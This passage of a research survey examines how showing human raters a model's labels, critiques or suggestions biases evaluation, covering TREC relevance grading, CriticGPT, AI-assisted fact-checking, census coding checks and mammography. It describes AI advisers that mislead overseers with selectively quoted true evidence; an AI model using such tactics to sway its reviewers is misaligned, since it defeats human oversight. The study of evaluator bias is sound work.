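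Thakur and colleagues also asked another person to regrade 537 sentences on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed, without help from either. When the assessor had worked alone, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. When the assessor had seen GPT-4o's label, the figures were 52% and 37%. Assessors had sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage.

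GPT-4o's label may therefore have corrected some mistakes. But the regrading covered only disagreements, so it excluded cases where an assessor wrongly accepted GPT-4o's label, which are the errors that exposure can create. One extra person also can't settle the right label, especially one who disagreed with both other labels in a noticeable share of cases.

### The dispute over replacing assessors

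The 2024 study concluded that Umbrela could replace fully manual grading for ranking search systems, and that having people filter and correct its grades brought little benefit. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on how language models interact in search evaluation, quotes the finding that the mixed procedures "do not appear to have obvious tangible benefits over fully automatic processes".

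The evidence only weakly supports the claim that human corrections add little to a model's grades. Testing it requires both mixed grades and fully manual grades for the same topics, and the study had no topics with both. The system-level figures also left little room for improvement. And if assessors partly follow the grades they see, their corrections will add little, which is a reason to hide the grades from assessors rather than to stop employing them.

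Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected to the broader conclusion because very weak systems are easy to tell apart from good ones and inflate the overall correlation. Among the top 20 systems, tau between manual and automatic rankings was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems were in opposite orders. These comparisons matter most because new research usually has to beat the best existing systems.

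Some of that fall is inevitable. Good systems have similar scores, and with 27 manually graded topics, grades from two human assessors might also have produced different rankings. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that statistical noise could explain some of the differences.

Their main objection was circularity, meaning that a system can use the same kind of model that will later grade it. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already raised the concern that a model that can grade passages can also rank them. A team at the University of Waterloo that included Clarke deliberately entered such a system in the 2024 track. The system gathered candidates from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o choose among them. It came 5th under automatic grading and 28th under manual grading.

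Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar by reordering each system's results according to Umbrela's grades. Most systems improved on the assessors' grades, so honest developers have good reason to do this. But Umbrela's grades were no longer a valid measure of the reordered systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on Umbrela's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 on the assessors'. Among the top five, the two rankings were closer to opposite than to identical, with a tau of −0.40.

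Human grades protect against circularity only if the assessors haven't seen the model's grades. If assessors had switched to Umbrela's grade in 40% of disagreements while grading those twelve systems, a system with a true score of 0.70 and an Umbrela score of 0.95 would have received roughly 0.80. It would have gained an advantage over systems that didn't use Umbrela, and the evaluators would have reported the result as human judgment.

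Dietz and colleagues call uncritical approval of a model's labels the "rubber-stamp effect". They recommend comparing fully manual labels with labels that people have verified, and planting wrong labels to check whether assessors notice them. Nick Craswell worked on both their paper and the 2024 study, so the criticism doesn't come only from the study's opponents. Ian Soboroff of NIST also worked on the study, yet Soboroff (2024) argued that when a model writes the answer key, no system can be measured as better than that model.

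NIST's assessors rejected 28% of the GPT-4o labels they saw, so they were clearly still reading the passages, and "rubber stamp" overstates what they did. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* says that people lose interest when grading long answers without help, but mentions highly paid assessors like NIST's as an exception. They may therefore be less likely than most annotators to approve labels without thinking, though the rise in agreement from 56% to 72% suggests that they still sometimes do.

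Research has since moved toward testing automatic judges more thoroughly. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that compares these judges with assessors on individual labels and the best systems, as well as on the overall ranking. The assessors' results stay secret until the end of each evaluation cycle so that the automatic judges can't learn from them. TREC Auto-Judge, a track for such judges, set its 2026 submission deadline for October.

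Assessors can still see model output, even though this secrecy keeps their labels from the models. The benchmark includes data from the 2025 track, in which the organizers say assessors edited lists of facts drafted by models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge built on one of those models might agree with the assessors partly because that model helped draft their answer key.

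## Raters checking factual claims with an AI assistant

AI developers train and test their models partly on people's ratings of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, the developer rewards a model for answers that raters prefer. If raters overlook a mistake, the model may learn to write answers that merely look right. Mistakes are getting harder to find, because checking a long program or a technical claim can take more time or knowledge than a rater has. Some developers therefore give raters an AI assistant that looks up sources, points out possible errors or proposes a rating.

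A developer could instead leave all the rating to models. Most research on supervising advanced AI already uses models in place of human judges, partly because it is cheaper and faster, according to *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, an announcement by researchers who left Google DeepMind to start a nonprofit. While at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues argued in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people will still be needed. Even a developer that relies on AI raters uses human labels to train and test them.

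A developer training a model wants correct labels, so an assistant that makes raters more accurate is useful even though it exposes them to a model's answer. But testing the assistant requires labels that it hasn't influenced.

### An AI critic for code review

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early assistant of this kind. It is a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code. To get code with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each answer.

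CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. In a test on ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes, some reviewers started from a critique written by CriticGPT. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone, but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. They contained fewer of these than CriticGPT's own critiques, because the reviewers often deleted its comments. The reviewers added their own comments less often, so CriticGPT probably strongly influenced which problems the reviews covered.

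The researchers then ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed the critique to another person, who marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Some of this gap is probably not due to the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and those may have been worse to begin with. Some reviewers may also have marked an answer down because CriticGPT reported a bug that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels, which could make the trained model worse.

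### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues tested how an AI assistant affected raters checking factual claims. Because the claims had an answer key, the researchers could count how often the assistant led raters into mistakes and how often it corrected their mistakes.

The researchers used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. They took the most common verdict as the assistant's answer and the share of usable runs that reached this verdict as its confidence.

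The raters came from Prolific and were not specialists in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues split them into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and each of the others saw a different selection from its output. All the raters could search the web themselves.

The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of these, so raters had many chances to adopt a wrong verdict. The table divides the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right, even for groups that didn't see the verdict. For wrong verdicts, the paper gives some results only as regression coefficients, and the figures marked "about" are percentages calculated from them.

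| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (not a significant change) |
| Verdict | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | About 53% |
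| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% | About 43% |
| Quotations, explanation, verdict and confidence | 84% | About 46% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw an explanation without a verdict also did better when the assistant was right, and not significantly worse when it was wrong.

### Similar accuracy, worse labels for testing

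Showing raters quotations, an explanation and a verdict together helped most when the assistant was right and hurt most when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 69.8%, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the assistant had little effect.

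The table implies that these raters switched about half the time when they disagreed with a correct verdict and 30% of the time when they disagreed with a wrong one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Their overall switch rate was just under 40%, close to that of the NIST assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels for citations.

Suppose the developer used the raters' labels to test the assistant on these 280 sentences, where its true accuracy was 60.5%. It would agree with unaided raters about 58% of the time, but with raters who had seen its explanation and verdict about 74% of the time. The assisted labels are at least as accurate as the unaided ones, yet they make the assistant look much better than it is. (This calculation treats every incorrect label as the opposite verdict, although a few raters said they couldn't decide.)

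Raters followed the assistant's mistakes despite several warnings. The tutorial said that the assistant could be wrong and that raters should use its information only as far as they thought it was valid. The display was titled "Experimental AI-generated Fact-check" and included a note that it could be misleading.

Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences that the assistant got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the assistant's explanation and verdict were right only about 40% of the time. Every form of assistance also made raters slower.

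An assistant may also stop raters from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that the option of consulting an AI almost eliminated such answers, even in an experiment with 310 people in which all the prepared AI answers were wrong. An evaluator would lose useful information, because "can't tell" answers identify items that need a specialist or a clearer question.

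### Evidence without a verdict

Search results with selected quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. They helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who see only the quotation have to draw their own conclusion, and Jain and colleagues suggest that a quotation can be useful even if the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it.

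This benefit is less certain than the harm from showing everything. The researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the same unaided group, and with so many comparisons, one result this strong (p = 0.023) could be due to chance. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped, but showing the full output with its confidence still lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

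An earlier experiment found a similar contrast between evidence and verdicts. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to check claims designed to be difficult. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia, while others saw ChatGPT's explanation, which included its verdict:

| | No help | Passages | Explanation with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
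| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

The second row is imprecise because each condition had only 16 people and ChatGPT was wrong on about a fifth of the claims. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1 minute with explanations. When Si and colleagues showed both together, people relied less on wrong explanations but were no more accurate than with passages alone.

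Adding evidence to a verdict doesn't have the same effect as removing the verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) always displayed an AI's verdict, with two source documents one click away. When the verdict was wrong, the 208 participants chose to use it 35.7% of the time instead of asking for more research. The share who opened both documents was 83% when there was no written explanation, but 55% to 57% when there was one. An explanation can therefore discourage raters from reading the evidence that would expose its mistakes. The experiment had no group without a verdict, so it can't show how many participants would have made the same mistakes unaided.

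### Dividing the work by the model's confidence

A developer can also use both people and a model without showing either one the other's answers. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to raters, taking the majority label. They compared the results over all 1,918 sentences:

| Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual unaided raters | 75.1% |
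| Assistant alone | 87.7% |
| Assistant when confident, unaided raters otherwise | 89.3% |
| Assistant when confident, raters with quotations otherwise | 91.3% |

Dividing the work helped because the assistant's accuracy fell more steeply than people's on difficult sentences. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the majority answer from unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, and the assistant was right 60.5% of the time. In the later round, raters who had assistance on every sentence still did worse than the assistant alone.

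The quotations may explain little of the last two points of improvement. The 91.3% came from a separate experiment open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided raters in the comparison came from the first round. In the later round, after unaided raters had also had more practice, dividing the work gave 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so the measured improvement is probably slightly too large.

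If the raters work without assistance, this method gives unexposed labels for the low-confidence sentences but leaves the rest unchecked. The published figures imply that the assistant was wrong on about 111 of the 280 low-confidence sentences and 125 of the other 1,638, so more than half of its mistakes were on sentences that no rater would see. The developer would also need labels for a random sample of those unseen sentences, as with the passages that Umbrela filtered out.

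A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller improvement when it divided 952 test questions between people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rose from 68.9% with the model alone to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On tasks that involved spotting deceptive AI behaviour, the model's confidence did not predict whether its answer was right. The study also let "unassisted" participants use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so some of them may have seen model outputs before answering.

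On difficult questions, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with explanations. When the model was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Some of them may have given the same answer without the suggestion, so this figure doesn't measure how often people changed their answers. Accuracy on these questions was 19.3% without the suggestions and 24.6% with them, so the suggestions did not appear to make people less accurate overall.

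### When the model chooses the evidence

Hiding the model's verdict from the expert doesn't remove the model's influence if the model also selects the evidence. Suppose the company's model judge wrongly passes an answer that cites an invented court case, then shows the expert three genuine quotations about the relevant law, none of which mentions the case. The expert may also pass the answer, even without seeing the judge's verdict, and the correction term will then miss the error.

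An AI assistant that argues for a wrong answer can mislead raters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had people judge answers about a text with help from either one AI adviser or two that argued for opposite answers. Advisers assigned a wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and left out those that disproved it. Judges chose the wrong answer 22% of the time with one adviser and 12% with two. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the advisers were human, those who argued for a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

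Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recorded people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 before and after GPT-4o argued for one side with cited sources. When GPT-4o argued against a correct judgment, 51% of people switched to the wrong answer. When it argued against an incorrect one, 75% switched to the right answer. Hearing two models argue opposite sides raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas hearing only one model left it almost unchanged. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing opposing arguments, but their raters had twice as much text to read and may have ignored it.

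These experiments don't measure the effect of selected quotations alone, because the adviser openly argued for an answer. The Google DeepMind study comes closer to measuring it. Raters who saw only search results and quotations agreed with the assistant's hidden verdict about 62% of the time, compared with 58% for unaided raters, and the increase came entirely from sentences on which the assistant was right. But the quotations weren't chosen to mislead, and raters could look for other sources.

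Selected evidence can mislead even if all of it is true. *JANUS* (2026), a test of misleading communication by language models, draws on research into "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. Raters may also judge evidence by superficial features. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants placed more trust in documents that contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names. An assistant that favours quotations with numbers could therefore influence labels even if every quotation is genuine.

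## Reviewers verifying emissions figures extracted by a machine

Statistical offices had to check labels on a large scale long before language models existed. In a census, clerks turn each person's description of their job into an occupation code. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that this kind of work, known as coding, took more than 300 person-years for the 1970 Swedish census. Even so, 13.5% of the occupation codes were wrong.

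To measure and reduce such errors, offices have a second person check some of the codes. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's answer and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, the checker codes the item without seeing that answer, and the office compares the two codes. Dependent verification therefore produces exposed labels, although the checker has seen a person's answer instead of a model's.

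### Checking the codes on death certificates

The US National Center for Health Statistics codes the medical conditions on almost 2 million death certificates a year. In 1973, checkers who saw the original codes found errors in 2.5% of them. In 1974, checkers worked independently and found errors in 3.2%, although the coding staff and their instructions had hardly changed.

*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) measured how many errors checkers missed when they could see the original codes. Ten of the office's better coders checked 8,973 death certificates from 1974 this way, and experts coded the same certificates independently. According to the experts, the original coders had made 1,180 errors, or 4.27% of all codes. The checkers caught 811 and missed 369, or 31%. Earlier studies had found that checkers who could see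 the original codes missed between 30% and 70% of errors, depending on how difficult the coding was.

The checkers also changed 357 codes that were right, which nearly offset the errors they missed. As a result, they reported 1,168 errors, almost exactly the true number, even though they were wrong about 726 individual codes. The 357 were only about 1.3% of the right codes, which far outnumbered the wrong ones.

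An office can't count on this. In earlier studies, checkers almost never changed a right code. Harris and French think the checkers were unusually keen to find errors because they knew researchers would analyse their work. The checkers also had to count some acceptable alternatives as errors in the study. In 1973, by contrast, the office paid cash awards for above-average volumes of work, and checkers had to retype a record only if they changed it.

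Even experts found fewer errors when they could see other people's codes. In a study by Harris and French, one expert coded each certificate independently, while another saw the codes of the original coder and one other coder. Excluding their own mistakes, the experts found errors in 4.27% of the original codes when working independently and 3.60% when they could see the codes. The same six experts took turns at both jobs, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

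Missed errors matter most when someone uses the error count to make a decision. In *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris considers an office that accepts a batch of work if checkers find no more than 7 errors in a sample of 90 codes. If checkers caught every error, the office would accept a batch with a 14% error rate about 5% of the time. If they missed half the errors, it would accept that batch 71% of the time. A company runs the same risk when it approves a judge for unsupervised use because its experts found few enough errors.

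### Why checkers miss errors

The problem persisted for decades. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which checkers missed at least half of coding errors. People who checked lists of housing units added only 81% of the missing units. Independent verification avoids much of this, but it costs more and has errors of its own. Lyberg had earlier found coders who disagreed with themselves on more than 10% of items when they coded the same material twice.

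Lyberg and colleagues trace the missed errors to four psychological principles:

- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept an answer without examining it properly.
- They rely on rules of thumb instead of assessing each case carefully.
- Liking or trusting the source can override their reasoning.
- They expect a system to follow some logic, so they may assume there is a good reason for an answer that is really a slip.

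Two of the same researchers, Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, later helped apply these principles to AI suggestions in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment that compared annotators who liked and disliked AI. The experiment tested whether extra work, first impressions and attitudes to AI affected how people reviewed suggestions. The researchers found no way to test the fourth principle directly.

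### Ten tables with known answers

*Bias in the Loop* had 2,784 participants, all US residents recruited through Prolific. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Companies divide these emissions into Scope 1 (direct emissions from their operations), Scope 2 (emissions from the electricity they buy) and Scope 3 (other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel). Participants saw a figure for one scope and year above each table, "according to the AI", and had to decide whether it was correct.

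The researchers used no AI in the experiment. They wrote the suggestions by hand and based the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in earlier work. Experts had already established the correct figure for every table, so the target label here is that figure rather than an unexposed expert's opinion.

The researchers randomly varied three things:

- Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.
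- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus for accuracy.

The results cover the other seven tables, where everyone saw four wrong suggestions and three right ones. The researchers measured two kinds of mistake:

$$\text{undercorrection} = \frac{\text{wrong suggestions approved}}{\text{all wrong suggestions}}, \qquad \text{overcorrection} = \frac{\text{right suggestions rejected}}{\text{all right suggestions}}.$$

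The earlier model of switching left out overcorrection, but an evaluator who counts rejected suggestions needs both rates. If the AI is wrong on a share $e$ of items, and $u$ and $o$ are the rates of undercorrection and overcorrection, reviewers will reject a share

$$e(1-u) + (1-e)\,o.$$

When $o$ is zero, the AI's apparent error rate is too low by the fraction $u$. Otherwise the two kinds of mistake partly offset each other, as they did with the death certificates.

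### Which errors the reviewers caught

How often participants rejected a wrong suggestion depended on what was wrong with it:

| Error in the suggestion | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as one with confused digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Value that broke the rules of the task | 31% |

The rules at the bottom of every screen included requirements that a figure cover the whole company and be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. A reviewer can catch a miscopied number by comparing it with the table. But a figure for a single country may appear in the table exactly as the AI gave it, so finding it there seems to confirm it even though it doesn't cover the whole company.

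The 31% appears to come from one table published by the airline JetBlue, so the exact figure may not apply to other rules. But the broader pattern also occurs among trained staff. Harris reports that dependent verification worked better for simple facts such as age, sex and place of birth than for medical conditions, which take extensive training to code.

Only 21% of participants approved a correct suggestion for the phone company BlackBerry, which they could judge only if they knew the difference between two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions. This suggests that participants didn't approve everything they failed to understand. Many evidently didn't know enough to judge the hardest tables, and they might have got them wrong without any suggestion.

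The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how often people switched to the suggested answer. Undercorrection gives only an upper limit on the switch rate for wrong suggestions. Suppose 40% of participants would have rejected the rule-breaking value if they had first worked out the answer themselves. Since 31% rejected it after seeing the suggestion, the switch rate would be $1 - 0.31/0.40$, or about 0.23, compared with undercorrection of 69%. The participants were also not experts, so the results can't show how a specialist would respond, such as a radiologist reading a mammogram beside an AI's suggestion.

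### Why missed rule errors harm the correction term

Careless slips, such as confusing digits, often cancel in an average because they make some emissions figures too high and others too low. But if an AI mistakes one country's emissions for the whole company's, every affected figure will be too low. Conceptual errors like this can therefore cause most of a model's bias even if they are a small share of its mistakes, and they were the errors reviewers missed most often.

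Suppose the company's judge still passes 80% of answers when the true rate is 70%, but is now wrong on 30% of answers. Two thirds of its errors are slips, equally common in each direction, and the rest come from passing answers that break a rule about citing sources. The slips cancel, so the rule errors cause the whole 10-point bias. If the company's experts review the judge's marks and catch 82% of the slips and 31% of the rule errors, as in the table, they will catch about 65% of all errors. But the correction term will remove only about 3 of the 10 points of bias, and the company will report 77%.

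The overall catch rate is misleading because it mostly reflects slips, which don't affect the estimate. The company's experts may know the rule better than the participants did, but the company can't assume they will apply it as reliably while looking at a plausible answer as they would without one.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Participants who had to enter the right value when they rejected a suggestion approved more suggestions, both right and wrong, than those who only had to mark it as incorrect. The principle of saving effort predicts this, because approving a suggestion took one click.

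These participants were also slightly more accurate in the simple comparison, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028). Approving more suggestions reduces accuracy on the wrong ones but raises it on the right ones, and here the gain was larger than the loss. The net gain was still tiny, about one extra correct decision for every seven people.

Some of the gain may have been luck. If each kind of error appeared in one of the seven tables, counting the wrong year and the wrong scope separately, the published rates imply that participants approved about 90% of the correct suggestions other than BlackBerry's. BlackBerry's table would then account for most of the overcorrection. Someone who doubted the BlackBerry suggestion but couldn't find a better value might have approved it to avoid entering one, and would have been right by accident.

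The researchers also fitted regression models that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task. In these models, participants who had to enter a value still made fewer corrections and fewer overcorrections, but their accuracy was not significantly different. The two analyses don't really conflict, because a two-point difference is small enough to lose statistical significance when the method changes, and the researchers compared several outcomes across several conditions. The safest conclusion is that the extra work made people approve more suggestions but hardly changed their accuracy.

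The extra approvals matter to an evaluator even if accuracy stays the same, because they make the AI appear to have fewer errors. The same could happen if the company's form asked experts to explain every "fail" but not every "pass", since experts would then have a reason to accept the judge's passes, including the mistaken ones. In the earlier formula, this would raise $s_{\text{pass}}$ without raising $s_{\text{fail}}$, and so raise the estimated pass rate. The researchers suggest having one group decide whether suggestions are correct and another supply the corrections.

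### Bonuses and attitudes to AI

The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure. It was £0.75 on top of a basic payment of £1.95, but only the most accurate 10% of participants would receive it, so many may have thought it wasn't worth pursuing. Participants may also have been trying hard already, and a bonus could not give them knowledge they lacked. Jain and colleagues offered fact-checkers a larger and more attainable bonus, but it didn't stop them from following an assistant's mistakes either.

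Participants spent the same average time on right and wrong decisions, so the time spent did not indicate which decisions were wrong. They also spent about as long on tables with wrong suggestions (54 seconds on average) as on tables with right ones (55 seconds).

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a survey that seemed unrelated. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors but rejected more correct suggestions, and were more accurate overall. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI more favourably, which suggests that evaluators who recruit people in the usual way may get reviewers who are fairly trusting of AI.

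The researchers didn't randomly assign attitudes, so a related trait, such as general caution, could explain the difference. The sceptics' higher accuracy also depended on the unusually high share of wrong suggestions. Suppose a sceptic rejects 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions than another reviewer, but also 5 points more of the right ones. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic would be about 3.6 points more accurate. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the sceptic would be about 4 points less accurate. A company whose AI is rarely wrong therefore wouldn't necessarily get better labels by hiring sceptics.

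An organization might get worse reviews if it uses its own AI developers as reviewers. The researchers point out that people who work on AI tend to view it favourably and may therefore miss more errors when they evaluate AI systems.

### Whether trust changes during the task

Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start handled the next seven tables much like those who saw three right ones. The researchers, who had expected first impressions to matter, suggest that people may hold beliefs about AI that a few examples can't change, or may judge each suggestion separately.

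There are other possible reasons. The tutorial had shown every participant a wrong suggestion, so they all knew that the AI made mistakes. A participant who didn't notice the early errors would have had no reason to become more suspicious. The experiment was also short, and fatigue or growing trust might change people's behaviour over hundreds of items.

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) looked for growing trust in a model's suggestions over a longer task. They had 21 students label tweets as supporting COVID-19 measures, opposing them, commenting neutrally or being unrelated. Each student labelled 100 tweets in each of two rounds. One group of seven worked without suggestions. A second group saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. For the third group, the model was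 also trained on each student's own labels after the first round.

Students accepted suggestions at almost the same rate in both rounds (73% then 72% with the fixed model, 68% then 69% with the updated one). Beck and colleagues conclude that the students remained critical of the suggestions. The steady rate suggests that their trust didn't grow, but it doesn't show that they were critical to begin with, because students who relied heavily on the model from the first tweet would also have a steady rate.

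*Bias in the Loop* tests more directly whether early mistakes affect trust, because the researchers randomly chose who saw them. Beck and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so their study can't show how students would have reacted to a run of bad suggestions. Neither study gives evaluators reason to expect reviewers to become more careful after a model makes a few mistakes.

The German study did have a group without suggestions, so we can estimate switching. Each student labeled 60 tweets that experts had also labeled, 30 in each round. Students matched the experts' labels on 71% of these tweets without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the updated one. Since the suggestions nearly always matched the experts' labels, these figures imply switch rates of roughly 0.7 with the fixed model and 0.4 with the updated one.

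These rates are imprecise because the groups were small. In the first round, both groups with suggestions used the same model, yet one group's accuracy was 90% and the other's was 84%.

The higher accuracy is also weak evidence that suggestions improve labels. The 60 test tweets came from the 200 the researchers had trained the model on, so its suggestions were right 97% of the time in one group and 94% in the other. A student who copied every suggestion would have beaten the average student in every group. On tweets outside its training set, the model was right only 68% of the time, slightly less often than students working without it.

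## Radiologists reading mammograms beside a planted suggestion

Many of the people who checked emissions figures didn't know enough to judge the hardest tables. Specialists might be harder to mislead. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by showing 27 radiologists mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong.

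### What a BI-RADS category records

The ratings came from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, which gives radiologists a common scale for what they see:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete, needs further imaging |
| 1 | Nothing abnormal |
| 2 | Benign finding |
| 3 | Probably benign, usually followed by another scan within months |
| 4 | Suspicious, usually followed by a biopsy |
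| 5 | Very likely cancer |

Category 6 covers cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis.

Researchers who test medical AI often have to use expert readings as the correct answers. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot is cancer, but doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal. Finding most of the cancers missed in those women takes years of follow-up. Neither method can establish which BI-RADS category is right, because the category describes how the image looks.

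*Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography* tested an AI system in Japan. Two radiologists agreed on a category for each image, then compared it with the AI's output. They knew the patients' biopsy and MRI results but still recorded category 1 when a cancer seemed to have left no trace on the mammogram. Their reference was therefore an expert opinion about what a careful reader could see, and seeing the AI's output first could have changed it.

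### Twelve wrong suggestions

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists believed that the suggested categories came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group. The last two columns show how often readers chose the right category:

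| Readers | Experience with mammograms | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They also rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, so deference to the system would be a natural explanation.

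But wrong advice can mislead readers even if they don't trust machines more than people. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading from an AI than one from a colleague.

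### Estimating the switch rate without unaided readings

Nobody in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment read mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Correct suggestions probably raised the 79.7% figure, so the fall to 19.8% probably overstates the harm done by wrong ones.

Suppose the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, and readers would have rated a share $q$ of them correctly without help. Let $s_r$ be the switch rate toward right suggestions and $s_w$ the rate toward wrong ones. Then

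$$\text{accuracy with right suggestions} = q + s_r(1-q),$$

$$\text{accuracy with wrong suggestions} = q(1-s_w).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$s_r(1-q) + s_w\,q,$$

a weighted average of the two switch rates. If the two rates are equal, the gap in accuracy is itself the switch rate: about 0.60 for inexperienced readers, 0.57 for moderately experienced ones and 0.37 for very experienced ones.

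Under the same assumption, unaided accuracy would be 49%, 57% and 72% for the three groups. For inexperienced readers, a wrong suggestion would then have lowered accuracy by about 30 points, and a right one would have raised it by about the same amount. The 60-point fall is the sum of these two effects.

If the rates differ, the data give only an upper limit for $s_w$. Assuming that right suggestions didn't make readers worse, $s_w$ was at most 0.75, 0.69 and 0.45 for the three groups. The data give no useful lower limit, because inexperienced readers might have rated only 20% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, in which case the wrong suggestions did no harm. That seems unlikely for radiologists, but only unaided readings could rule it out. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the other 28, some of the gap is due to that difference in difficulty.

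### Reading the same images with and without AI

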